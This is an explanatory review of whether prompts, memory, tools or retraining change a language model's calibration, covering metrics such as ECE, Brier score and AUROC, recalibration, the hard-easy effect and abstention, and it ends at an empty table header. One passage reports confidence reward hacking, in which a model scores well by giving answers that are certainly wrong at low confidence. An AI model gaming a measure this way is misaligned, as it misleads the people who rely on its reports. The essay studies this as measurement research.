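# Whether prompts, memory and tools can change a language model's calibration, compared with changes to its weights

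## Calibration, and two ways to change a model's behaviour

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. By the usual definition, 80% of the answers to which a model assigns a probability of 80% should be correct (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*).

Suppose a company runs a model that answers customers' tax questions and states 90% confidence in every answer. The company checks a few hundred answers and finds that 60% are right. The overconfidence gap, meaning average confidence minus accuracy, is 30 percentage points.

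To fix the problem, the company can either rewrite the text that the model receives before each customer's question, for example by adding an instruction to admit doubt, or retrain the model. Rewriting takes an afternoon, and the company can restore the old text in a minute if the new text makes things worse. Retraining takes data, computing time and access to the model itself, which a firm that rents a model over the internet may not have. So it matters whether rewriting the text can fix the problem as well as retraining can.

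### Weights and context

A language model is a neural network, made up of many simple processing units in connected layers. Each connection has a strength, which is a number called a weight. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. Once training stops, the weights are fixed. Using the finished model is called inference, and ordinary inference does not change the weights.

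The context, which varies, is all the text in front of the model as it produces its next token (a word or piece of a word): the company's instructions, the customer's question, any documents or search results, and whatever the model has written so far. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, represent the model as p_θ(y | x), the probability of an output y given an input x, where θ stands for the weights. Retraining changes θ, while every other method changes x or what happens to y afterwards.

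A model with fixed weights θ can act differently under different text because any function can return different outputs for different inputs. Still, it is surprising how much the behaviour can change. *Learning without training* (2025) describes the output as effectively what it would be if the model had quickly learned something from the context, though no weight has changed. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, prove an exact version of this for the designs in current use.

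Their argument is short enough to follow. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has an attention step, which mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one, and then a small network that processes the result. Let z be the list of numbers that reaches the small network when the current token stands alone, and z′ the list that reaches it when the context is there too. The network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, so with the context it computes Wz′. Now delete the context and add this patch to W:

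ΔW = W(z′ − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

Multiplying the patched matrix by z gives Wz + W(z′ − z) = Wz′, because zᵀz cancels ‖z‖². The patched network therefore computes without the text what the original network computed with it. A further patch, to the numbers that scale the network's output, removes the remaining difference (barring a zero in the wrong place), and the same reasoning applies to each layer in turn.

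A prompt is therefore equivalent to a temporary edit of the weights. This patch depends on the token, so the algorithm has to compute a new one for every token the model generates, and the patch no longer applies once the text is removed. Retraining makes one change that applies to every question, including questions that look nothing like the training examples. The proof supplies a matching patch for any context, but it doesn't supply a text with the same effect as any given change of weights. Only experiments can settle whether some prompt has the same effect on calibration as a given training run.

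### Scaffolding and training

Scaffolding, in the broad sense, is everything around a model whose weights stay fixed, including plain text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more narrowly as additional software that helps a model with certain tasks, such as an external calculator.

The simplest piece of scaffolding is the system prompt, instructions that the operator writes and software places before every conversation. An honesty instruction is prompt text that tells the model to be truthful, admit doubt or decline to answer when unsure. Persistent memory stores text from earlier sessions or tasks and puts it back into the context later, so the tax model's context could start each day with a record of its last fifty answers and which were wrong.

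Tools let the model call other software and read the output. An evidence tool, such as web search, returns outside information that may be outdated or wrong. A verification tool returns a definite result, such as whether code runs or crashes. The two probably affect the model's confidence differently, because search results, unlike a crash, can make a bad answer look well supported.

In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and the answers are compared or combined. This can leave the context unchanged, whereas prompts, memory and tools all work by adding text to it. In a review step, the same model or another one checks a draft before the user sees it.

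Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from an enormous quantity of text. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing a document but not much use as an assistant. Instruction tuning then turns the base model into an assistant, using two techniques whose objectives Pres and colleagues write out side by side. Supervised fine-tuning takes pairs of an input x and a desired output y, and adjusts the weights to maximise the sum of log p_θ(y | x), which makes the desired outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answer instead of copying a desired one, a scoring rule gives that answer a reward, and training adjusts the weights to increase the expected reward. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. Developers also use both techniques later,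 for narrower purposes.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger and more capable. If those outputs are phrased confidently, the student can learn the phrasing without learning everything that justified it in the teacher.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) likewise separates methods that alter the model (distillation, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback) from prompting and similar methods, which alter the procedure at the time of use. Real products mix the two. If a developer trains a model specifically to use a search tool, comparing its performance with and without search measures the effect of the tool and some of the training together.

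### Four places to read confidence

So far the tax model's confidence has been a single number, the 90% it writes. One number was enough for older machine-learning systems. A classifier that sorts pictures into cats and dogs assigns a probability to each label, and its confidence is the probability of the label it picks. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, give three reasons why confidence is harder to measure in free text. Many different strings can express the same answer. Training on human feedback and the method of choosing tokens can skew the token probabilities. And there are too many possible outputs to add up the probabilities of all the correct ones.

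Researchers read confidence in four places instead.

At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of "B" can be used directly as the model's confidence in that answer. Longer answers need a rule for combining token probabilities. If the probabilities are multiplied, a four-token answer with 0.8 for each token scores about 0.41, while a one-token answer at 0.8 scores 0.8. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) describes a common remedy, the geometric mean, which gives 0.8 in both cases. But *I-CALM* (2026) points out that such scores depend on the combining rule, and that an answer's length and wording can distort them. For example, a model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" looks unsure about the capital of France, even though both answers name the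 same city.

**Verbalized confidence** is a probability, or a phrase such as "fairly confident", that the model writes out when asked. Eliciting it requires no access to the model's internals. Researchers ask for it in different ways. Michael and colleagues ask for a probability on every option of a multiple-choice item. Pres and colleagues consider a number that the model gives before answering, which estimates its chance of getting the question right rather than the chance that a particular answer is correct. It isn't obvious where such numbers come from. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) sets out two accounts. The number may be a readout of the token probabilities, in which case it can't contain any information that they lack. Or it may reflect a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, in which case it might contain additional information.

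**Agreement between samples** can be used to measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question ten times and grouping the answers by meaning. Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence, which belongs to one specific answer, from uncertainty, which is the spread over all possible answers. If seven answers match, confidence in that answer is 70% whether the other three agree with each other or all differ, but the spread is wider if they all differ. This method measures consistency, so a model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer all ten times and receive a confidence of 100%. It also requires ten runs instead of one.

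**The choice to answer or decline.** Declining to answer is called abstention, and the share of questions a model answers is its coverage. A refusal is hard to interpret because it may come from doubt or from a rule, such as one against giving tax advice. Refusals are easier to interpret when the model is told the score for each outcome. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) offer a model 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is above zero only when p is more than two thirds. A model that passes has therefore acted as though its chance of being right were below two thirds, even if it states a higher confidence.

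All four readings can differ for one model on one question. The tax model might write 95%, put a probability of 0.7 on the tokens of its answer, repeat that answer in six samples out of ten, and decline to answer when a mistake loses two points. These differences need not be a malfunction, because the four procedures measure somewhat different things, but any claim about "the model's calibration" has to specify the reading. The differences also complicate comparisons of repairs. An honesty instruction could greatly lower the written number without changing the sampled answers, so a researcher would find a large effect or none depending on which of the two they measured.

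### Accuracy and honesty

A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is better calibrated, but less accurate, than one that is right 85% of the time and always states 99%. The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so a change in either can narrow it. If a good search tool raises the tax model's accuracy from 60% to 90%, the gap closes even though the model still writes 90% on every answer. Customers are better off, but the model is no better at lowering its confidence when it is likely to be wrong, and the gap would open again on a harder set of questions.

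Honesty is also a separate matter. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between what a model states, what it believes, and what is true. A lie is a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it, while an inaccuracy is a belief that differs from the truth. The paper uses "belief" in a limited sense, to mean the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a different one.

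The same scheme applies to probabilities. Suppose the tax model gives 90% under every neutral way of asking, and also gives the customer 90%. Its report is sincere but wrong by 30 points. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a similar example from football, in which linesmen do their best to report whether a player is offside but sometimes get it wrong. Telling such a linesman to be honest would achieve very little. Now suppose the model gives 60% under neutral questioning but 95% when its system prompt tells it to reassure customers. An honesty instruction could help here, because the model already gives a better number when asked neutrally. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

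AI developers don't always keep the two ideas apart. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists "calibrated" as one component of honesty in the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. According to the constitution, Claude should have uncertainty that fits the evidence, which concerns its beliefs, and should avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, which concerns its statements. A line in a prompt can plausibly change how much confidence Claude conveys, but it is much harder to say whether it can change how well Claude's uncertainty fits the evidence.

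*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a system whose 60% confidence corresponds to 60% accuracy can still mislead people if it gives them only an unqualified assertion. If the company recalibrated its model but showed customers only the sentence "You can deduct this", customers would be wrong as often as before, with no warning.

### The question

How much does each kind of change affect calibration, and in what way, when the model, the questions and the way confidence is measured stay the same? For a training method, "the same model" means one model before and after training. For distillation, it means the student before and after, because comparing the student with the teacher would mix the effect of the method with the differences between the two models.

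Two prompts can both close the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy, but do so in different ways. Suppose the tax model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, all at 90% confidence. One new prompt lowers confidence in every answer to 60%. This is a uniform shift, the same for right and wrong answers, and the company could have got the same result without a new prompt by subtracting 30 points from each number. Another prompt leaves 50 answers at 90%, of which 45 are right, and lowers the other 50 to 30%, of which 15 are right. Average confidence is again 60%, but it has fallen by an average of 15 points for the right answers and 52.5 for the wrong ones. This is a differential shift, and it improves discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The company can now see which 50 answers to send to a tax adviser, which it couldn't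 do when all 100 had the same confidence.

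## How calibration is measured

System A is the tax company's original system, which gives 90% confidence on every answer. System B is the version with confidence lowered to 60% throughout. System C gives 90% confidence on 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 30% on the other 50, 15 of which are right. The company would want System C, but several popular measures give B and C the same score.

All of these measures need a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) already supply both. Yet they found no calibration results in the developers' public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Outside researchers therefore do most of the measuring,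 and they choose their own questions, prompts and formulas.

### The measures

The overconfidence gap is 0.30 for System A and zero for B and C. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the gap can understate miscalibration. Suppose a system states 100% confidence in half its answers and 20% in the other half, and 60% of each half are right. The gap is zero, although every stated confidence is off by 40 points.

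Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of this cancelling. It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, acc_b is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. The system with a gap of zero now gets an ECE of 0.40, System A gets 0.30, and Systems B and C both get 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that anyone can push ECE towards zero by predicting the overall accuracy on every question, as System B does.

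The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence c and outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so System A scores (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.33. System B scores 0.24 and System C 0.15. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a system gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right and the system states confidence c, the expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². Its slope in c is 2(c − p), so the expected score is lowest when c = p.

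A good Brier score can come from calibration or from discrimination. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, credits Murphy, writing in 1973, with splitting the score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. If each group k contains the answers that share one confidence value, the split is:

Brier = Σ (n_k / N)(conf_k − acc_k)² − Σ (n_k / N)(acc_k − acc)² + acc(1 − acc)

Reliability, the first sum, measures miscalibration. Resolution, the sum after the minus sign, measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, so it lowers the score of a system that separates good answers from bad. Uncertainty, acc(1 − acc), depends only on accuracy and is 0.24 for all three systems. System A scores 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33, System B scores 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and System C scores 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. Moving from A to B improves the Brier score by 0.09 through better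 calibration alone, and moving from B to C improves it by another 0.09 through better discrimination alone.

AUROC measures only discrimination, as the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. System C's 60 right and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and 750 are ties, so AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81. Under A and B every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. AUROC doesn't measure overconfidence because it uses only the order of the confidence values. A system that gave 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1.

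Mean confidence on incorrect predictions (MCIP) comes from Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*:

MCIP = (1/|W|) Σ c_i, over the answers i in W

W is a set of wrongly answered questions. Xuan and colleagues compared a model without tools, the same model with tools, and a version trained to use them, and included in W only the questions that all three got wrong. A difference in MCIP therefore can't come from the models getting different questions wrong. But MCIP ignores right answers. A prompt that made a model write 10% on everything would lower MCIP to 0.10, a very good score, even though the model would also be giving only 10% to its right answers.

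| Measure | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Mean confidence, wrong answers | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Mean confidence, right answers | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

### Recalibration as the baseline

System B's numbers are System A's with 30 points subtracted from each. This is a crude form of post hoc recalibration, in which a company fits a formula to past results and uses it to correct raw confidence. The subtraction requires knowing only that 60% of the answers are right, while producing System C's numbers requires information about individual answers.

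The two commonest formulas work on log-odds, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), which turns 50% into 0, 90% into 2.2 and 10% into −2.2. Writing σ for the reverse conversion, temperature scaling is

corrected c = σ(logit(c) / T)

and Platt scaling is

corrected c = σ(a × logit(c) + b).

A temperature T above 1 pulls every number towards 50%. With T = 5.4, temperature scaling turns System A's 90% into 60%. Platt scaling has an extra term, b, that can move all the numbers up or down.

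That extra term matters for models that are wrong more often than right. Dividing a positive number by T never makes it negative, so temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below 50%. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that if all of a model's confidences exceed 50% and its accuracy is below 50%, its ECE stays above 0.5 minus the accuracy at any temperature. Shen then tested eleven small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and the limit applied to eight of the 22 pairings. Gemma 3 1B, for example, correctly answered 25.5% of the grade-school science questions in ARC-Challenge. Its ECE was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3.2 3B on trivia, with an ECE of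 0.568 before correction, 0.302 after temperature scaling and 0.008 after Platt scaling.

Gemma 3 1B's corrected confidence had an ECE of 0.030, which would look impressive for a new prompt, but its AUROC was still 0.516, so it was almost useless for finding the model's mistakes. Shen proves that temperature scaling cannot change AUROC, and neither can Platt scaling when a is positive, as it was in all 22 pairings. Both methods then keep the answers in the same order, and AUROC depends only on that order.

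A test of any prompt, tool or training run should therefore compare it with a fitted formula as well as with the untouched model. If a new honesty instruction cuts ECE from 0.30 to 0.10 and Platt scaling cuts it to 0.02, the instruction has done less than simply rescaling the model's confidence would. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) apply this test to coding agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. A rise in AUROC is stronger evidence, since neither formula can produce one.

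A differential shift, in which confidence falls further on wrong answers than on right ones, should be read alongside AUROC because rescaling alone can produce it. Suppose a system gives 95% wherever System C gives 90%, and 85% wherever System C gives 30%. It is badly overconfident, but it ranks answers in the same order as System C, so its AUROC is already 0.81. Platt scaling can convert its numbers into System C's exactly. Confidence then falls by an average of 17.5 points on right answers and 49 on wrong ones, although the formula has added no information about any answer.

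Temperature scaling also has to be fitted properly to serve as a strong baseline. Xuan and colleagues compared their training method with temperature scaling, but fixed T at 1.5 instead of fitting it. For one model on one set of search questions, this lowered ECE only from 0.528 to 0.500. A fitted temperature would probably have lowered it much further.

Recalibration also requires someone to grade a batch of answers to the same kind of question. Shen used 200 per task. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Applying the science temperature to TruthfulQA would have left nearly all the overconfidence in place. On maths problems, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that 50 graded examples were often enough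 for isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase instead of a smooth curve, but the corrections carried over unevenly to other datasets and models. However, in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which covers language models that grade other models' answers, temperature scaling still helped across domains under three wordings of the confidence prompt.

A prompt that only matches Platt scaling could still be useful in a new area of tax law where nobody has graded any answers yet, because a prompt, unlike Platt scaling, doesn't need them. But matching Platt scaling wouldn't be evidence that the prompt had improved the model's discrimination.

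### How the scores can mislead

ECE depends on where the researcher draws the bin edges, and the effect is larger for language models because their stated confidence clusters on a few numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models and found that each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses on a scale of 0 to 100. Most bins are then nearly empty, and moving an edge can shift a large block of answers into a different bin. For the same GPT-5.2 answers to the same questions, ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. With 15 and 20 equal-width bins, it was 0.095 and 0.102. So a prompt that appears to cut ECE from 0.08 to 0.05 may have changed it by less than a different choice of bins would. ECE is not always this sensitive to binning. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of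 calibration across languages, Llama 3's ECE outside English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for every bin count from 10 to 25.

Like the overconfidence gap, ECE can improve just because accuracy has risen. In Shen's results for the Gemma 3 family on science questions, the 1B model was right 25.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.687, while the 12B model was right 89.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.068. AUROC did not improve, going from 0.516 to 0.509. Across all the models, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 whatever the size, so ECE fell because accuracy rose towards a stated confidence that hardly changed.

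In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn of the same effect during reinforcement learning. They add a measure called positive calibration error, which excludes underconfidence by counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Rising accuracy can still lower this measure, so it only partly solves the problem.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy, through its uncertainty term. In an extreme example from *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3 got 23.1% of Chinese four-option questions right, less than expected from guessing, with an average confidence of 23.2%. A system with the same accuracy that gave 23.1% confidence on every question would have a Brier score of 0.18. System B has a worse score, 0.24, even though it is far more accurate and at least as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Brier scores from different question sets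 therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

Calibration scores should be reported alongside accuracy, because a model can improve its score by giving wrong answers with low confidence. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries its best and states 50% confidence, its expected Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence, its score is zero. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can arise in training on ordinary datasets. One of the training variants that Xuan and colleagues tried had an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.94 on search questions, the best figures of any variant for that model, but its accuracy was 22%, compared with 43% under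 ordinary training.

Every measure here depends on answers being graded correctly. In one of Oliveira's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the three winners of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics with 100% confidence, but the automatic grader marked the answer wrong because it included a middle initial missing from the answer key. An error like this adds the largest possible penalty, 1, to the sum used to calculate the Brier score, and is indistinguishable there from overconfidence.

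A "26% improvement" in an ECE of 0.30 could mean a fall of 26 percentage points, to 0.04, or a fall of 26% of the original value, to 0.22. Papers often give the relative reduction, which is usually the larger figure. Ma, Wen and colleagues, for instance, cut ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, a relative reduction of about 71% and an absolute one of 30.7 points. Relative reductions also make small changes look large when the error was already small. Going from 0.02 to 0.01 is a 50% reduction, but no user would notice it.

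### The hard-easy effect

The choice of questions can decide whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points overall, but there were large differences in both directions. On logic problems from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o's average confidence was 86% but it got only 36% right, making it overconfident by about 50 points. On reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, its average confidence was 79% and it got 93% right, making it underconfident by 14 points.

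Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Logic problems and reading questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which little else varies. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, then asks it to guess the age of death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider margin makes the question easier. The researchers use US Social Security life tables to calculate the actual chance that a guess falls within the margin, so they can compare the model's confidence with a known probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome.

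When the margin increased from one year to 20 years, the models' average confidence rose 46 points, from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability rose 82 points, from 9.6% to 92.0%. Michael and colleagues explain that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds less to difficulty than accuracy does, so overconfidence grows as questions get harder. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, fits this account. The models in that experiment could recognise the hardest tasks, but below that level their ratings of difficulty barely tracked their own success.

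Some models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than others. Michael and colleagues calculated how many points of overconfidence each model gained per point of difficulty. A score of 0 means that confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and 1 means that it doesn't adjust at all. The average was 0.17 for five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.73 for the other six models. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The reasoning models may have done better partly because they had memorized the life tables, which are public. An automated check found strong signs of the tables in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But memorization can't easily explain the whole difference, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.18 and showed such signs in only one of 751 answers.

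This effect makes honesty instructions hard to evaluate. Suppose an instruction lowers GPT-4o's confidence by 15 points on every question. Overconfidence on the logic problems would fall from 50 points to 35, which looks like a success, but underconfidence on the reading questions would rise from 14 points to 29. Two researchers could therefore test the same prompt on the same model and reach opposite conclusions, each correct for the questions used. A convincing test needs both easy and hard questions, with separate results for each.

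### Measuring abstention

Coverage and error rate describe the result when a model may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose the company tells its software to withhold any answer with confidence below 50%. System C answers 50 questions and gets 5 wrong, for a coverage of 50% and an error rate of 10%. Systems A and B each answer every question and get 40% wrong.

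The error rate alone is easy to game, since a model that answered one trivial question and declined the other 99 would have no errors. Researchers therefore need to know whether the declined questions are those the model would have got wrong. *I-CALM* uses a two-stage test to find out. The model first answers or declines, and for every question it declines, the researchers then demand a best guess and grade it. That yields two rates:

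- error capture, the share of would-be wrong answers that the model declined to give;
- correct-answer retention, the share of would-be right answers that it did give.

The score J is the share of wrong answers a system declines plus the share of right answers it keeps, minus 1. It is 1 if the system declines every wrong answer and keeps every right one, and 0 if it declines without regard to correctness. System C declines 35 of its 40 wrong answers and keeps 45 of its 60 right ones, so J = 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. A system that declined half the questions by coin toss would have the same coverage as System C, but a J of about 0. The method assumes that the forced guess is what the model would have answered without the option to decline, which is plausible but hard to check.

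Moving the threshold trades coverage against errors, and plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. Shen's proof about order also applies here, so recalibrating with a strictly increasing formula leaves the curve unchanged. Recalibration does make a cut-off of 80% correspond to an actual 80% chance of being right, but only on the task it was fitted to. Shen chose thresholds on the science questions that kept errors within 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA with uncorrected confidence. All five models tested exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points.

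## Three views of what scaffolding can do

Researchers disagree about how far scaffolding can improve calibration, and most of their claims fit one of three views. On the training view, training sets a model's calibration and context mostly changes the wording. On the elicitation view, the model already has usable information about its errors, and the right text can bring it out. On the two-part view, prompts change the general level of confidence, but better discrimination needs new information. Each view combines claims from several papers, and few researchers defend all of any one view. Some papers contribute premises to two views.

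### The training view

The training view starts from how developers turn a base model into an assistant. Many train a reward model on human preferences to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the assistant's scores. Leng and colleagues, cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are right. Training then makes confident answers more probable, including the wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with the assistants built from them and traced most of the miscalibration to the training after pretraining.

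Ordinary test scoring also encourages guessing, as *I-CALM* notes. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a pass earn nothing, a model with a 5% chance of being right still scores higher on average by guessing. Pretraining may also not teach a model to state its confidence accurately. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) argues that a perfect imitator of human writing would reproduce human calibration, and most people are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

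The other premise is that a prompt adds no information about which answers are wrong. The tax company's honesty instruction is the same before every question, so it doesn't indicate that the answer about foreign pensions is wrong and the one about home offices is right. If so, an instruction can make the model state lower confidence in general, but can't make it do so specifically for the wrong answers. Training on graded answers can, because the grades show which answers are wrong. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is not enough for good calibration, and that fine-tuning on a fairly small set of graded answers works much better.

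Xuan and colleagues make a similar claim about tools, writing that overconfidence in tool use "cannot be resolved through prompt engineering alone", but their pilot study supports this only weakly. Its prompts told one small model to use tools and did not aim to improve calibration, and the version trained for tool use was also overconfident with web search. The pilot shows that neither an ordinary tool prompt nor ordinary tool training solves the problem. Training models with a reward for calibration did help, but Xuan and colleagues did not compare it with a prompt written for the same purpose.

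If an honesty instruction raised AUROC as much as training does, on several models and on unfamiliar tasks, that would be evidence against the training view. A drop in ECE is consistent with the view, because prompts can reduce ECE by lowering the model's stated confidence.

### The elicitation view

An instruction doesn't need to supply knowledge of which answers are wrong if the model already has it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, describe poor verbalized confidence as "a failure to read out signals that are already present". Their linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the numbers inside a model as it runs, could estimate how often the model would get a question right, even when the prompt had not mentioned confidence. On the elicitation view, text that changes how the model turns such signals into a written number could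 produce a differential shift without retraining.

Miao and Ungar found that a model's internal signals for confidence and accuracy conflicted when it had to solve a problem and rate its confidence at the same time. This suggests using prompts that ask for the answer and the confidence rating separately.

The text could also give the model a different role. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues place the model's answer in the user's message, as though the user had proposed it, and then ask the model how likely the answer is to be right. They suggest that a model assigns higher confidence to an answer presented as its own, and that this framing puts the model in the position of an observer.

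The main prompt in *I-CALM* states payoffs of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, so answering is better than declining only when the chance of being right is above 70%. The prompt also includes a request for a confidence score and five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. This text is the same for every question, so if the model declines mainly the questions it would have got wrong, as the paper reports, the information about which ones to decline must come from the model.

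That is a good argument against the strictest form of the training view, but it doesn't show that the information was previously unreported. The company could also ask for a confidence score and withhold the answers with the lowest scores. *I-CALM* has to beat this simpler method, and it does so with some models but not others.

These papers also claim less than the full elicitation view. *I-CALM* aims to improve the choice of which answers to give, not the model's factual knowledge, and describes its method as a complement to training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say that their reframing does not remove the root causes of overconfidence. Miao and Ungar's remedy changes the model's internal activations as it runs. It leaves the weights unchanged, but a firm that uses a model through an API usually can't apply it.

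The elicitation view would be wrong if a probe with full access to the model's internals was no better than the model's written confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. It would also fail in practice if probes kept finding information that no prompt could get the model to express.

### The two-part view

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) divides forecasting into two jobs: sorting cases into groups and assigning a probability to each group. Systems B and C both assign accurate probabilities to their groups, but only System C has sorted the answers. On the two-part view, a prompt mostly changes the probabilities, and better sorting requires new information.

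*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim about prompts. It found that prompt wording mainly changes the distribution of the reported numbers, and that asking a model to reflect its internal probabilities didn't significantly help. The paper compares verbalized confidence to a channel that loses information. If a model writes 90% for many different internal states, nobody can recover the differences from the number. Prompts can still help to some extent on this account, because a prompt that makes a model use more of the scale can preserve more of the ranking of its internal confidence.

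The main source for the claim about new information is *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025). It found that a model is generally no better than an unrelated model at predicting whether the first model's answers are right. *Generalized Correctness Models* attributes the ability to predict correctness to records of past results, which can enter through training, examples in the context or a correction formula. If this is right, whether a method uses information about outcomes matters more than whether it works through the weights or the context.

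The two-part view needs a definition of "new information", or its defenders could explain away any successful prompt by saying it must have contained some. A reasonable definition is text that depends on the particular question or on how past answers turned out. This includes search results and graded records but excludes a fixed honesty instruction, so a fixed instruction that reliably raised AUROC would be evidence against the view. An instruction to work through every problem twice is an awkward case, because it adds no information under this definition but the extra computation might still improve discrimination.

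The strictest version of the two-part view, that prompts never affect discrimination, is false. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Token-probability confidence then ranked the answers differently, which rescaling alone cannot do. The ranking improved for every pairing of model and dataset, but most of the improvement came from replacing a bare question with an instruction to give a short answer, so the bare question may have been a poor baseline. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), paraphrasing the confidence prompt improved the ranking for one model and worsened it for another. These results are consistent with a weaker version of the view, that prompts can change discrimination but a fixed prompt cannot be relied on to improve it.

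### Where the views part

| Question | Training view | Elicitation view | Two-part view |
|---|---|---|---|
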